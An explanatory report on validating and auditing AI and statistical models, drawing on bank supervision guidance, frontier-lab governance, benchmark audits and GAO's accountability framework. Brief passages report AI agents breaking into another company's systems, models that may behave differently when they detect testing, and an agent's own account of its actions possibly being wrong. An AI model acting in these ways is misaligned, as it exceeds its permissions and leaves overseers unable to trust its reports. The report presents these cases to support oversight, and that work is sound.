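When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI that SR 26-2 excludes. Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. In June, the Reuters report *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, carried by CNA, still described the request as planned. The FDIC has published its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that this one concerns the agency's IT examinations.

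According to CNA's unnamed sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve did not wait for the comments before asking banks, in routine examinations, how they used AI in lending and sanctions screening, what human oversight they had, and whether they had controls such as kill switches. The sources said the regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

The OCC went further on 4 November, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the federal government's new term for AI, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) concentrates on generative and agentic systems. It suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation and more direct human oversight, and it lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among sixteen components for examiners to consider.

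The framework handles simple systems more sensibly than SR 26-2 does. The OCC observes that a rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Under SR 26-2, technical design largely decides whether a system is in scope, even though it makes no difference to a claimant whether a neural network or a list of rules stopped their payment.

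Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's point that staff who oversee a high-consequence system need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. This is close to the competence and influence described in SR 11-7 in 2011. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so a validator can't cite it as a rule that a bank has broken. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive, with much about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

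Outside the law firms, Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the lack of definitive guidance on generative and agentic AI does not remove a bank's obligation to face the risks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use, although the recent guidance stopped short of rules. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three agencies to rescind policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, because she believes the changes leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. Her letter, as FedScoop describes it, was about examiners' powers in general, so it bears on SR 26-2 only indirectly.

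Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many banks below the $30 billion threshold may get more guidance on AI from state examiners than from SR 26-2.

### Reviewers inside AI companies

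The companies that build the most capable AI systems also have reviewers, but they set the rules for those reviewers themselves. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks from its models, OpenAI assigned the review to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. Leadership makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

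By SR 11-7's standards, the advisory group is probably strong on competence. But its influence depends on leaders who also want to release products, and its members may hold shares that would gain value from a successful release. The board committee is more separate from the people who build the models. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from staff. The arrangement would be much stronger if every rejected recommendation went to the committee automatically.

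Anthropic placed more of the responsibility on one person. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the policy provided for reports about the officer's own conduct to go to the board. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder. He clearly had the skill and influence for the role. A bank examiner applying SR 11-7 in 2011 would have asked about his incentives, because a chief science officer works very closely with the people who build the models.

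Anthropic has rewritten this policy several times since 2023, so anyone judging the officer's authority over a particular release needs the version in force on the release date. Both companies can change these rules on their own, as the benefits agency could if no law fixed its validator's powers.

Neither the advisory group nor the officer does the work of an internal auditor. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes auditors who would be independent of senior management and report to the board. They could identify ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

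Schuett concedes that an audit function adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. The last problem may be worse in AI than in banking, because few auditors know how to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. His evidence comes mainly from other industries, so it shows that the idea is reasonable but not how much it would help an AI company. A company that already relies on its board to stop a release has a fairly strong reason to try an audit function, since the directors otherwise depend on what the managers they oversee tell them.

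### Signs that a reviewer is independent only on paper

To find out whether a reviewer can say no, an outsider should start with the record of past reviews. The Federal Reserve considered a reviewer's influence to be shown by a pattern of cases in which a bank had changed a model, or its use, because of validation. If no model has ever been changed, restricted or refused after a review, either the builders are very good or the reviewer has no influence.

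The number of reviews helps to tell these apart. Suppose one model in ten reaches the validator with a flaw serious enough to require a change. If the validator has reviewed three models, there is a 73% chance that none of them had such a flaw, so a clean record is almost no evidence either way. Over forty models the chance drops to about 1.5%. A clean record can also hide effective challenge, because builders sometimes fix a problem quietly after talking with the validator. The outsider should therefore compare the version the builder submitted with the version management approved.

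The outsider can easily check dates, which are hard to explain away. A validation report signed the day before launch, after months of public announcements, probably had little chance of stopping anything. A temporary exception that the agency has renewed four or five times suggests that nobody has the authority to end it. If the draft report called a flaw "serious" and the final version calls it "an area for enhancement", the outsider should ask who requested the change and what new evidence they had.

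The reviewer's own tests are also worth checking. A validator who has never drawn a separate sample, and whose figures all appear in the builder's report, has added little beyond sign-off, even if their job title and reporting line are right.

The outsider can also ask what happened to the last person who objected. If the validator who delayed a launch two years ago lost her bonus or moved to a less important job, her successor will know about it. If nobody can remember an objection, the outsider can ask the validator who would receive one, whether the model would stay off while it was being considered, and who could overrule it. A validator with real authority should be able to answer without first asking the head of payments.

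## Validating a system before and during use

A validator with the authority to refuse a model starts by making an inventory of the agency's models. Often nobody has a full list, because one unit bought software that contains a model and another built a spreadsheet that gradually became one. The validator then decides how deeply to examine each system and arranges access to it. SR 11-7 divides the examination into three elements: conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense), ongoing monitoring (whether the model runs and people use it as intended), and outcomes analysis (whether its outputs match what happened).

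### The inventory and the depth of review

The Federal Reserve wanted one party to keep an inventory of every model in the bank, even if each line of business kept its own. Each entry was to include the model's purpose, actual use, restrictions, input sources and date of last update. It was also to include the people responsible for development and validation, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the model should remain valid. A variant that needed its own validation was to have its own entry. In SR 26-2, the agencies only call an inventory common industry practice and say that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risks.

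The inventory should also show which models feed others. Suppose the benefits agency has a second, seemingly minor model that sorts incoming mail and sends one appeal letter in ten to the wrong office. If the agency counts appeals to find out how many flags were wrong, the lost letters make the benefits model look more accurate than it is.

To set the depth of review, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies combine two things in SR 26-2. Materiality consists of exposure (how much depends on the output) and purpose. Inherent risk comes from the model itself and rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it, and gaps in its data. The agency's ratings might look like this:

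| System | Exposure | Purpose | Inherent risk | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits model | 8,000 flags a year | Suspends payments | High, because it learned from past decisions that may be wrong | Full validation before launch, regular checks of outcomes afterwards |
| Mail sorter | 500,000 letters a year | Routes letters to offices | Low, because the categories are clear | A short test, then monitoring |
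| Staffing forecast | One annual budget | Plans caseworkers' hours | Moderate, because there are few years of data | Review of the method, yearly comparison with the real workload |

The mail sorter handles by far the most cases, so a rating by volume alone would put it first. Whether a decision can be reversed also matters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on AI agents in finance, starts from the principle that large, irreversible decisions deserve deeper scrutiny than advice that staff can easily override. The agency can restore a suspended payment, but that won't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

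Owners have a reason to rate their own systems low, since a low rating means less review, so the validator should at least confirm each rating. Ratings also go out of date. For an immaterial model, SR 26-2 suggests little more than monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. The mail sorter would become material once the agency began closing claims whenever a reply did not arrive on time.

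### Access to the system

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a validator can submit claims to the benefits model and see which ones it flags. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score behind each flag. With white-box access, the validator can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the builder's own test results.

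Black-box access is enough to measure how often the flags are right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this access should be the legal or contractual minimum, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit and the same tests work whatever is inside it. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they miss rare failures, and that a builder who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

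Outside-the-box access would probably help the agency's validator most, because a page of documentation might reveal the data team's mistake about appeals, while inspecting the weights would not.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each of these resources helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor's network was. In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is roughly what one would expect, since the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

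In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final predictions scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of how many queries it made. Seeing the score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and seeing two of the three internal layers added another 0.05 or 0.06 each.

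This result qualifies the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The guarantee holds only if the developer passes on the real answers. The benefits validator can avoid the problem by taking flags from the live system's records instead of using a test connection that the data team runs.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internal layers, the auditors averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they reached 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. But on kinds of lies missing from their training, auditors with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67, and for some kinds more access made them worse. All these audits were simulations in which Goyal and colleagues knew the right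 answers, and the first two used tiny models with five inputs. The effect sizes may not carry over to a real audit, but it seems likely that the useful kind of access would still depend on the question.

According to Brundage and colleagues, outside reviewers' access to the most capable AI systems is often limited to black-box queries and remains at the developer's discretion. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded levels of access. The third level would probably give evaluators more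 than 20 business days, because white-box methods take time.

A validator who can't get the necessary access should say so in the report, next to the conclusions affected by the lack of access. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

### Conceptual soundness

The validator begins by reading the builder's explanation of the model and asking for evidence behind each important choice. The Federal Reserve expected a comparison with alternative approaches and a check that the data represented the cases the model would face. At the benefits agency, the data team trained the model on three years of past investigations, for which caseworkers had mostly picked claims from self-employed people. The model may therefore have learned to identify the claims caseworkers used to investigate, which only partly overlap with the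 bad claims.

A model with hundreds of inputs may have no underlying theory to assess. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that it may be more practical to compare the model with others or to use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to a result. Such a measure could show the validator that frequent changes of address raise the score a lot. A caseworker then has to judge whether frequent moves are a sign of fraud or of poverty.

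The validator also tests how the model reacts to changed inputs. In a sensitivity analysis, she might raise each flagged claimant's reported income by 1% and run the model again. The model is fairly stable if 80 of the 8,000 flags disappear, but if 1,500 disappear, many suspensions depend on income differences as small as rounding. She should also change several inputs together, because changes that are harmless separately can have a large effect when combined. A stress test uses extreme values, such as a household with twelve children or a month in which claims double.

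A reverse stress test starts from a disaster and works backwards. The validator might assume that the model has wrongly suspended 1,000 people in one week, ask what could have caused it, and find that a single corrupted file from the tax office would be enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends this method when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which it argues is normal with AI agents.

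When these tests found a weakness, the Federal Reserve wanted management to consider changing the model, relying on it less, limiting its use, or starting again with a new approach.

### Ongoing monitoring

Monitoring begins when the model goes into use. One part of it, process verification, checks that the inputs are still complete and accurate and that the code running is the approved code. Suppose the tax office switches its income file from monthly to annual figures. Each claimant's income now appears twelve times higher, and the model flags thousands of people, although it is as good as it was at its last validation. A daily check of average income would catch the error before any payment stopped.

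Another part of validation is benchmarking, which compares the model with a different model or data source. The agency could run a checklist of five simple rules alongside the model. If the checklist picks out 7,000 of the 8,000 claims the model picked, that is mildly reassuring, but both may rely on the same faulty income data. The Federal Reserve warned banks against taking false comfort from a close match. It also noted that a mismatch doesn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction.

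The third part is the analysis of overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. The Federal Reserve treated overrides as often a sign that a model needs revision if their rate was high or if they consistently improved the results. To find out whether overrides improve the results, somebody has to check whether the staff or the model was right.

Suppose caseworkers must confirm each flag and they reject 800 of the 8,000. The validator has other caseworkers re-examine 100 of the rejected flags and 100 of the accepted ones. These reviewers agree with 95 of the rejections, so the overrides are clearly improving the results, but they find that 47 of the accepted flags were wrong. Over a year, the original caseworkers would catch about 760 wrong flags and let through about 3,400. A caseworker with sixty flags to confirm before five o'clock may be approving most of them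 unread. Anyone who looked only at the 10% override rate would think the model was doing well.

### Outcomes analysis on 400 flags

Before launch, the data team runs the benefits model on a year of recent claims without suspending anyone, and it produces 8,000 flags. The team must not have used these claims to build the model. The Federal Reserve also said that setting aside part of the development data is no substitute for a back-test, which uses data from a different period. A model trained on random claims from 2023 to 2025 may do well on other claims from those years but badly on claims from 2026, after the benefit rules change.

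The validator draws 400 of the 8,000 flags at random and gives the files to experienced caseworkers, who decide each case afresh without seeing the model's scores. They find that 192 of the flags, or 48%, are correct. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the validator calculates a margin of error. The standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 400), or about 0.025, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 43% to 53%.

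The data team's figure of 60% is well outside the interval. If 60% of the flags were correct, the validator would expect about 240 correct flags in a sample of 400, and she would get 192 or fewer in about one sample in a million. The best estimate is that 52% of the 8,000 people flagged each year are wrongly flagged. That is 4,160 people, compared with 3,200 under the data team's figure. Even at the favourable end of the interval, almost 3,800 people a year would be wrongly flagged.

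The validator could easily have missed this with a smaller sample. If 24 of 50 flags had been correct, the estimate would still be 48%, but the interval would run from 34% to 62%, and the data team could say that the result was consistent with their claim. Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many files.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the caseworkers can also make mistakes. For the 60% figure to be correct, they would have to have wrongly cleared one in five of the bad claims and made no mistakes in the other direction. The validator can check this by giving 100 of the files to a second group of caseworkers and counting how often the two groups disagree.

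The sample also contains no unflagged claims, so it can't show how many bad claims the model misses. Suppose the validator draws another 400 from the 192,000 unflagged claims, and the caseworkers find 8 bad ones. That is 2%, or 3,840 missed claims a year, the same number the model catches. Because this estimate depends on only eight files, the real number could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 7,500. So the model finds perhaps half of the bad claims, and possibly only a third.

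Finally, the validator looks for groups in which the model does worse. If 80 of the 400 flags concern self-employed people and only 24 of those are correct, the accuracy for that group is 30%, with an interval of about 20% to 40%. She planned this comparison because of what she had learned about the training data. If she had instead checked twenty groups and picked the worst, its result could have been due to chance, and she would have needed a fresh sample to confirm it.

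### Approval, restriction or refusal

The agency should decide what accuracy it needs before the validator reports. Otherwise the payments division, which asked for the model because it was 60% accurate, may well lower its requirement to match the 48% result. Suppose management agreed beforehand to let flags suspend payments automatically only if at least 60% were correct. The whole interval lies below 60%, so the validator cannot support approval for that use.

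The decision to refuse the model altogether depends on what else it could be used for. By the validator's estimates, about 7,700 of the 200,000 claims are bad, or just under 4%. Among flagged claims, the share is 48%, so a caseworker who reads flagged files finds bad claims about twelve times as often as one who reads files at random. Rather than lose this advantage, the validator can recommend restricting the model to selecting which files caseworkers read first, with no payment stopped until a caseworker has decided the case.

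Reading 8,000 flagged files a year at 45 minutes each takes 6,000 hours, the work of nearly four full-time caseworkers. If the agency can't spare them, caseworkers would click through flags they had no time to read, and refusal would be a better recommendation than the restriction. Refusal would also be right if the flags were hardly more accurate than a random choice, or if nobody could establish their accuracy. For self-employed people, the validator might recommend turning the model off until the data team has rebuilt it on better data.

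A result is harder to act on when its interval includes the standard. If the caseworkers had found 228 correct flags, or 57%, the interval would have run from 52% to 62%, so the model might meet the 60% standard or miss it by as much as eight points. The validator could then check more files while the agency ran the model under the same restriction.

### The Basel back-test

Bank supervisors have a detailed rule for uncertain results of this kind, set out in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The committee, which sets international standards for banks, had decided to let them use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. A model that understates risk reduces the capital a bank must hold, so supervisors needed a test whose results a bank could not explain away.

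The test uses a one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level, which losses should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Each quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, which are the days in the past year when it lost more than the model's figure. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone.

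The zones are necessary because accurate and inaccurate models often produce the same count. The committee calculated the chances of each count with the binomial distribution, which treats each day as a separate draw with a fixed probability of an exception. The figures below follow from its tables.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
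| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of those that cover only 97% of days. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4%, but supervisors would then accept 37.5% of the models with 97% coverage. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, which is why the committee rejected using one. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the loss figure at 99% coverage is nearly 25% larger than at 97%.

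The consequences also come in steps, and in the green zone there are normally none. In the yellow zone, the supervisor asks for more information and generally raises the bank's capital requirement with the number of exceptions. A model in the red zone almost certainly has a problem, and the supervisor may forbid its use. The version now in force, the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, renames the yellow zone amber. It sets the multiplier on the capital requirement at 1.50 in the green zone, rising from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and 2.00 in the red zone.

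Banks must now count exceptions in two ways and use the higher number. One count uses the bank's actual results. The other uses the profit or loss the bank would have made if it had kept its end-of-day positions unchanged. This second count leaves out fee income and trades made during the day, which can hide a model's faults or make a sound model look faulty.

The test is slow to detect a bad model. If a new model reports half of what an accurate one would, and results follow a normal distribution, the bank should see an exception on about 12% of days. It would reach the red zone after about 80 trading days, or nearly four months, and a trading desk can lose a great deal of money in that time. The test also ignores the size of a loss, so a loss that exceeds the limit by a dollar counts the same as one that exceeds it by a billion. The Federal Reserve therefore told banks to also check whether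 exceptions came in clusters and whether losses matched the model at other percentiles.

The benefits agency has an easier statistical problem than a bank does. About half of the agency's flags are wrong, so its validator can learn a lot from 400 files, while a bank looking for a one-in-a-hundred event learns little from 250 days. The agency could still copy the zones, including a middle one where a result automatically triggers more testing and a temporary restriction.

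### Bought-in models

If the agency buys the benefits model, the vendor may refuse to hand over the code or the training data. The Federal Reserve still expected banks to validate their own use of vendor models. Banks were supposed to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design and intended use, test results, and a clear statement of where using the model could be problematic. If they couldn't get the code, they could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. SR 26-2 keeps the principle in a much shorter form.

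The validator can do much of her work without the vendor's help. She can still sample 400 flagged claims for caseworkers to decide, and she can submit altered claims to see how the flags change. If the vendor won't say which claims it used for training, she can test only on claims that arrived after the vendor delivered the model. The agency must do this testing itself because a vendor's average results are a poor guide to how a model performs for one customer, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

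Conceptual soundness is the hardest thing to validate. Sensitivity analysis can show that a small change in income removes a flag, but it can't show that the vendor counted every unappealed flag as correct. The validator might infer a problem like this if the vendor claims 60% and the caseworkers find 48%, but she couldn't tell the vendor what to fix. For a model that stops people's payments, this is a good reason to buy from someone else or to allow only the restricted use.

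The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It can ask for the vendor's test results broken down by type of claim, a description of the training data, notice of every update, and permission for the validator to examine the code at the vendor's offices. The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to have a plan in case a vendor withdraws the model or goes out of business.

### Generative and agentic systems

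Suppose the agency replaces the benefits model with a chatbot that reads each claimant's file and recommends whether to suspend payment. SR 26-2 does not cover such systems, but the validator still has to deal with this one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) lists the assumptions that such a system breaks. Bank validators are used to models that turn known inputs into a number in a fixed way. An AI agent may take different actions after identical instructions, and its actions depend on the language model, the documents it retrieves and the software tools it can call. It can also act directly, for example by changing a database. The inventory entry would therefore have to cover the instructions, document collection, tools and permissions, because changing any of them can change the agency's decisions.

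Validation is difficult partly because there may be no single correct output. Two good caseworkers could write quite different but acceptable assessments of the same file. The validator can have caseworkers write down in advance what any acceptable assessment must contain, such as the right benefit rule and every relevant payment. She should also find out how often caseworkers agree. If two of them reach the same decision on only 85% of files, a chatbot that agrees with each of them on 85% of files may be as good as a colleague.

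The chatbot may also give different recommendations for the same file. If it recommends suspension in seven of ten runs, the validator can learn little about that claimant's chances from a single run. She needs several runs per file, and the agency has to decide whether it can defend a suspension that would not have happened on another run. If the system can also suspend payments, she should check the payment records afterwards, because the system's report of what it did may be wrong. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

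The Federal Reserve wanted strict control over model changes, with only approved people able to alter the code and every alteration recorded. But a vendor that runs the language model on its own computers can replace it overnight without any action by the agency, and the last validation then covers a system no longer in use. The agency can ask for a fixed version and run the same 200 old files through the chatbot every week to look for sudden changes. When a new version arrives, the validator can compare it with the old one on the same files, as the Federal Reserve recommended for adjusted models, but only if the vendor keeps the old version available.

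### Faulty tests

Vendors of generative systems often support their claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for trusting AI agents' scores. An agent must be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and the scoring must correctly reflect whether it succeeded. Two OpenAI audits in 2026 found that one of the most popular programming benchmarks met neither condition, and that its recommended replacement had many of the same faults.

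SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI selected the 500 in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

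The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for the model, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that legitimately solved all the others would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

Other scores were too high because the problems and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or fixes, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

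OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks.

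If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of them all, then at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that the model passed. Some of those passes may be genuine, but some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about its judgments of them, though it gained little by retracting its own advice.

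Faulty tests also affect agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven of the recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks. Some tasks sent the agent to search engines that no longer worked or to pages that blocked automated visitors, and one was impossible on the computer setup supplied with it. The paper recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release to confirm that someone can solve them, accepting every valid solution, and reporting how often the scoring rejects correct work.

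The benefits agency should therefore give little weight to a vendor's benchmark score, which in any case measures almost nothing relevant to benefit claims. The agency needs its own test files and needs to keep them private. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. If the validator sends 400 files to a chatbot without that guarantee, she may not be able to reuse them to test the next version.

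A system built by an AI agent needs to be tested as independently as one built by a human. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which had agents try to improve scientific models, kept the final test data away from the agent that did the work. A second agent calculated the scores with standard code, and a third checked the records for signs of cheating. The researchers had first compared the third agent's judgement with that of humans. They had also closed off shortcuts exposed by pilot runs. They did not compare the agents with human scientists, so the scores don't show whether a person would have done better.

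Validators have also begun to use AI agents to read a builder's documents and draft findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) argues that such an agent must never have the authority to waive a test or approve a model. It also warns against measuring the agent's value by comparison with manual work. Suppose validators at the benefits agency used to find 10 problems per model by hand, and now find 18 with digital records, a set of automatic tests and an agent. If they would have found 17 with the records and tests alone, the agent has added one. The agency can measure the agent's contribution only by validating some of its models with the records and tests but without the agent.

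## Auditing with the GAO accountability framework

The benefits agency may not act on a validator's evidence, even when that evidence is good. An auditor checks whether it did, and GAO's 2021 framework gives government auditors a procedure for this. GAO is independent of the departments whose systems it examines.

Suppose the agency followed the validator's advice and for the past year has used the model only to choose which files caseworkers read first. An auditor now begins an audit using GAO's framework.

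### Four principles and 31 practices

GAO organises the framework under four principles and divides them into 31 key practices.

| Principle | Key practices | A question for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9: six for the organisation, three for the system | Who can switch the model off? |
| Data | 8: five on development data, three on data in use | Did the training claims represent all claimants? |
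| Performance | 9: four for components, five for the whole system | Do caseworkers have time to read the files the model picks? |
| Monitoring | 5: three on continuous monitoring, two on continued or wider use | How far can accuracy fall before the agency acts? |

To identify key practices, GAO held a two-day forum with 23 experts, conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. It counted a practice as key if at least two independent sources described it as important for implementing an AI system. GAO says that experts validated the practices, meaning that it asked the forum's participants to comment on a draft. It did not test whether agencies that follow the practices end up with better systems.

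GAO says that not every practice applies to every system, and its framework sets no acceptable level of performance. To judge whether 48% of flags is enough, an auditor needs a standard from somewhere else, such as the 60% that management agreed on before validation.

### Collecting, reviewing and interviewing

Under each practice, GAO lists questions for the agency and gives the auditor much the same three steps: collecting documents, reviewing them against the practice, and interviewing the people involved.

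Each step can expose a problem that the others miss. The benefits agency's plan might promise caseworkers training on the model every six months, and its training log might show sessions in January and July. The caseworkers might then tell the auditor that each session was a ten-minute video about logging in. The auditor would have passed the training without these interviews, but would still need the plan to know what the agency had promised.

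GAO sorts evidence into testimony, documents and physical evidence. Auditors get physical evidence by direct inspection or observation, such as watching a caseworker handle flagged files for an hour. They need enough relevant, valid and reliable evidence to support a finding, and interviewing twenty managers who repeat the same policy adds little to interviewing one.

### Practice 1.2: who has authority over the model

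In practice 1.2, GAO calls for clear roles, responsibilities and delegated authority, so that the agency can operate the system effectively, correct it in time and keep overseeing it. The auditor asks the benefits agency for its organisation chart, the charter of any board that governs AI, and the policies on who may do what.

She finds that an AI board has "oversight" of the model, but no document says who can switch it off. In interviews, the head of data says the head of payments would decide, while the head of payments says the board would. The board's chair says the board only advises and meets every three months.

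GAO also tells auditors to assess whether the structure allows timely corrections, so the auditor looks for a time when the agency needed one. In March, the tax office sent a faulty income file. Caseworkers complained the same afternoon, but the model used the file for another 19 days and flagged 3,000 claims it would not have flagged with correct data. At 45 minutes each, reading those claims takes 2,250 hours, or about four and a half months' work for the caseworkers assigned to flagged claims.

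The agency would also have failed if the official it named didn't know about the duty or lacked the computer permissions to carry it out. To pass, it could show that one official and a deputy have the authority, that all staff know who those two people are, and that the official acted promptly the last time something went wrong.

### Practice 4.2: how much drift is acceptable

A model's performance can decline even if nobody changes the model. GAO distinguishes data drift, a change in the statistical properties of the inputs since training, from model drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the predicted outcome. If a new housing rule brings in many more claimants under 25, the benefits model has data drift. If rents rise and honest claimants begin to move house as often as dishonest ones, the model has model drift, because frequent changes of address no longer indicate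 a bad claim.

Under practice 4.2, GAO wants the agency to decide in advance how much data drift and model drift it will accept, based on the system's purpose and risks. The auditor requests the monitoring plan, the statistical tests behind it, and any document that explains how the agency chose its limits. She then asks the people who monitor the system whether those limits are appropriate.

The benefits agency's plan says only that the data team will watch for "significant deterioration", and it sets no threshold for the share of flags that should be correct. At validation, 48% of flags were correct. From April to September, caseworkers upheld only 36%, and the data team recorded the figure every month without doing anything about it.

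Even if the plan contained a limit, the auditor would have to judge whether it was sensible. The model raises about 670 flags a month, so the share that caseworkers uphold will move a few points by chance. With a floor of 47%, the agency would get a false alarm in about three months out of ten, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. With a floor of 43%, the low end of the validator's interval, it would get a false alarm about once in 200 months and would still have caught the fall in April. A careless auditor would accept a floor of 20%, but the share upheld would probably never fall that low.

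If the agency had set a floor of 43% and then ignored the breach, the failure would fall under practice 4.3, which covers the results of monitoring and the corrections that follow.

### Writing up a finding

Government auditors build a finding from four elements. The criteria are what should happen, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause explains the difference between them, and the effect is the harm that difference caused or could cause. The two findings at the benefits agency might read as follows.

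| Element | Authority (practice 1.2) | Drift (practice 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The agency should define who has authority over the model, so that it can make timely corrections | The agency should set and document an acceptable range of drift |
| Condition | No document says who can switch the model off, and managers disagree about it | The monitoring plan contains no limit |
| Cause | The agency wrote the board's charter before it had the model and never updated it | The data team wrote the plan before validation, and nobody had the job of adding a limit afterwards |
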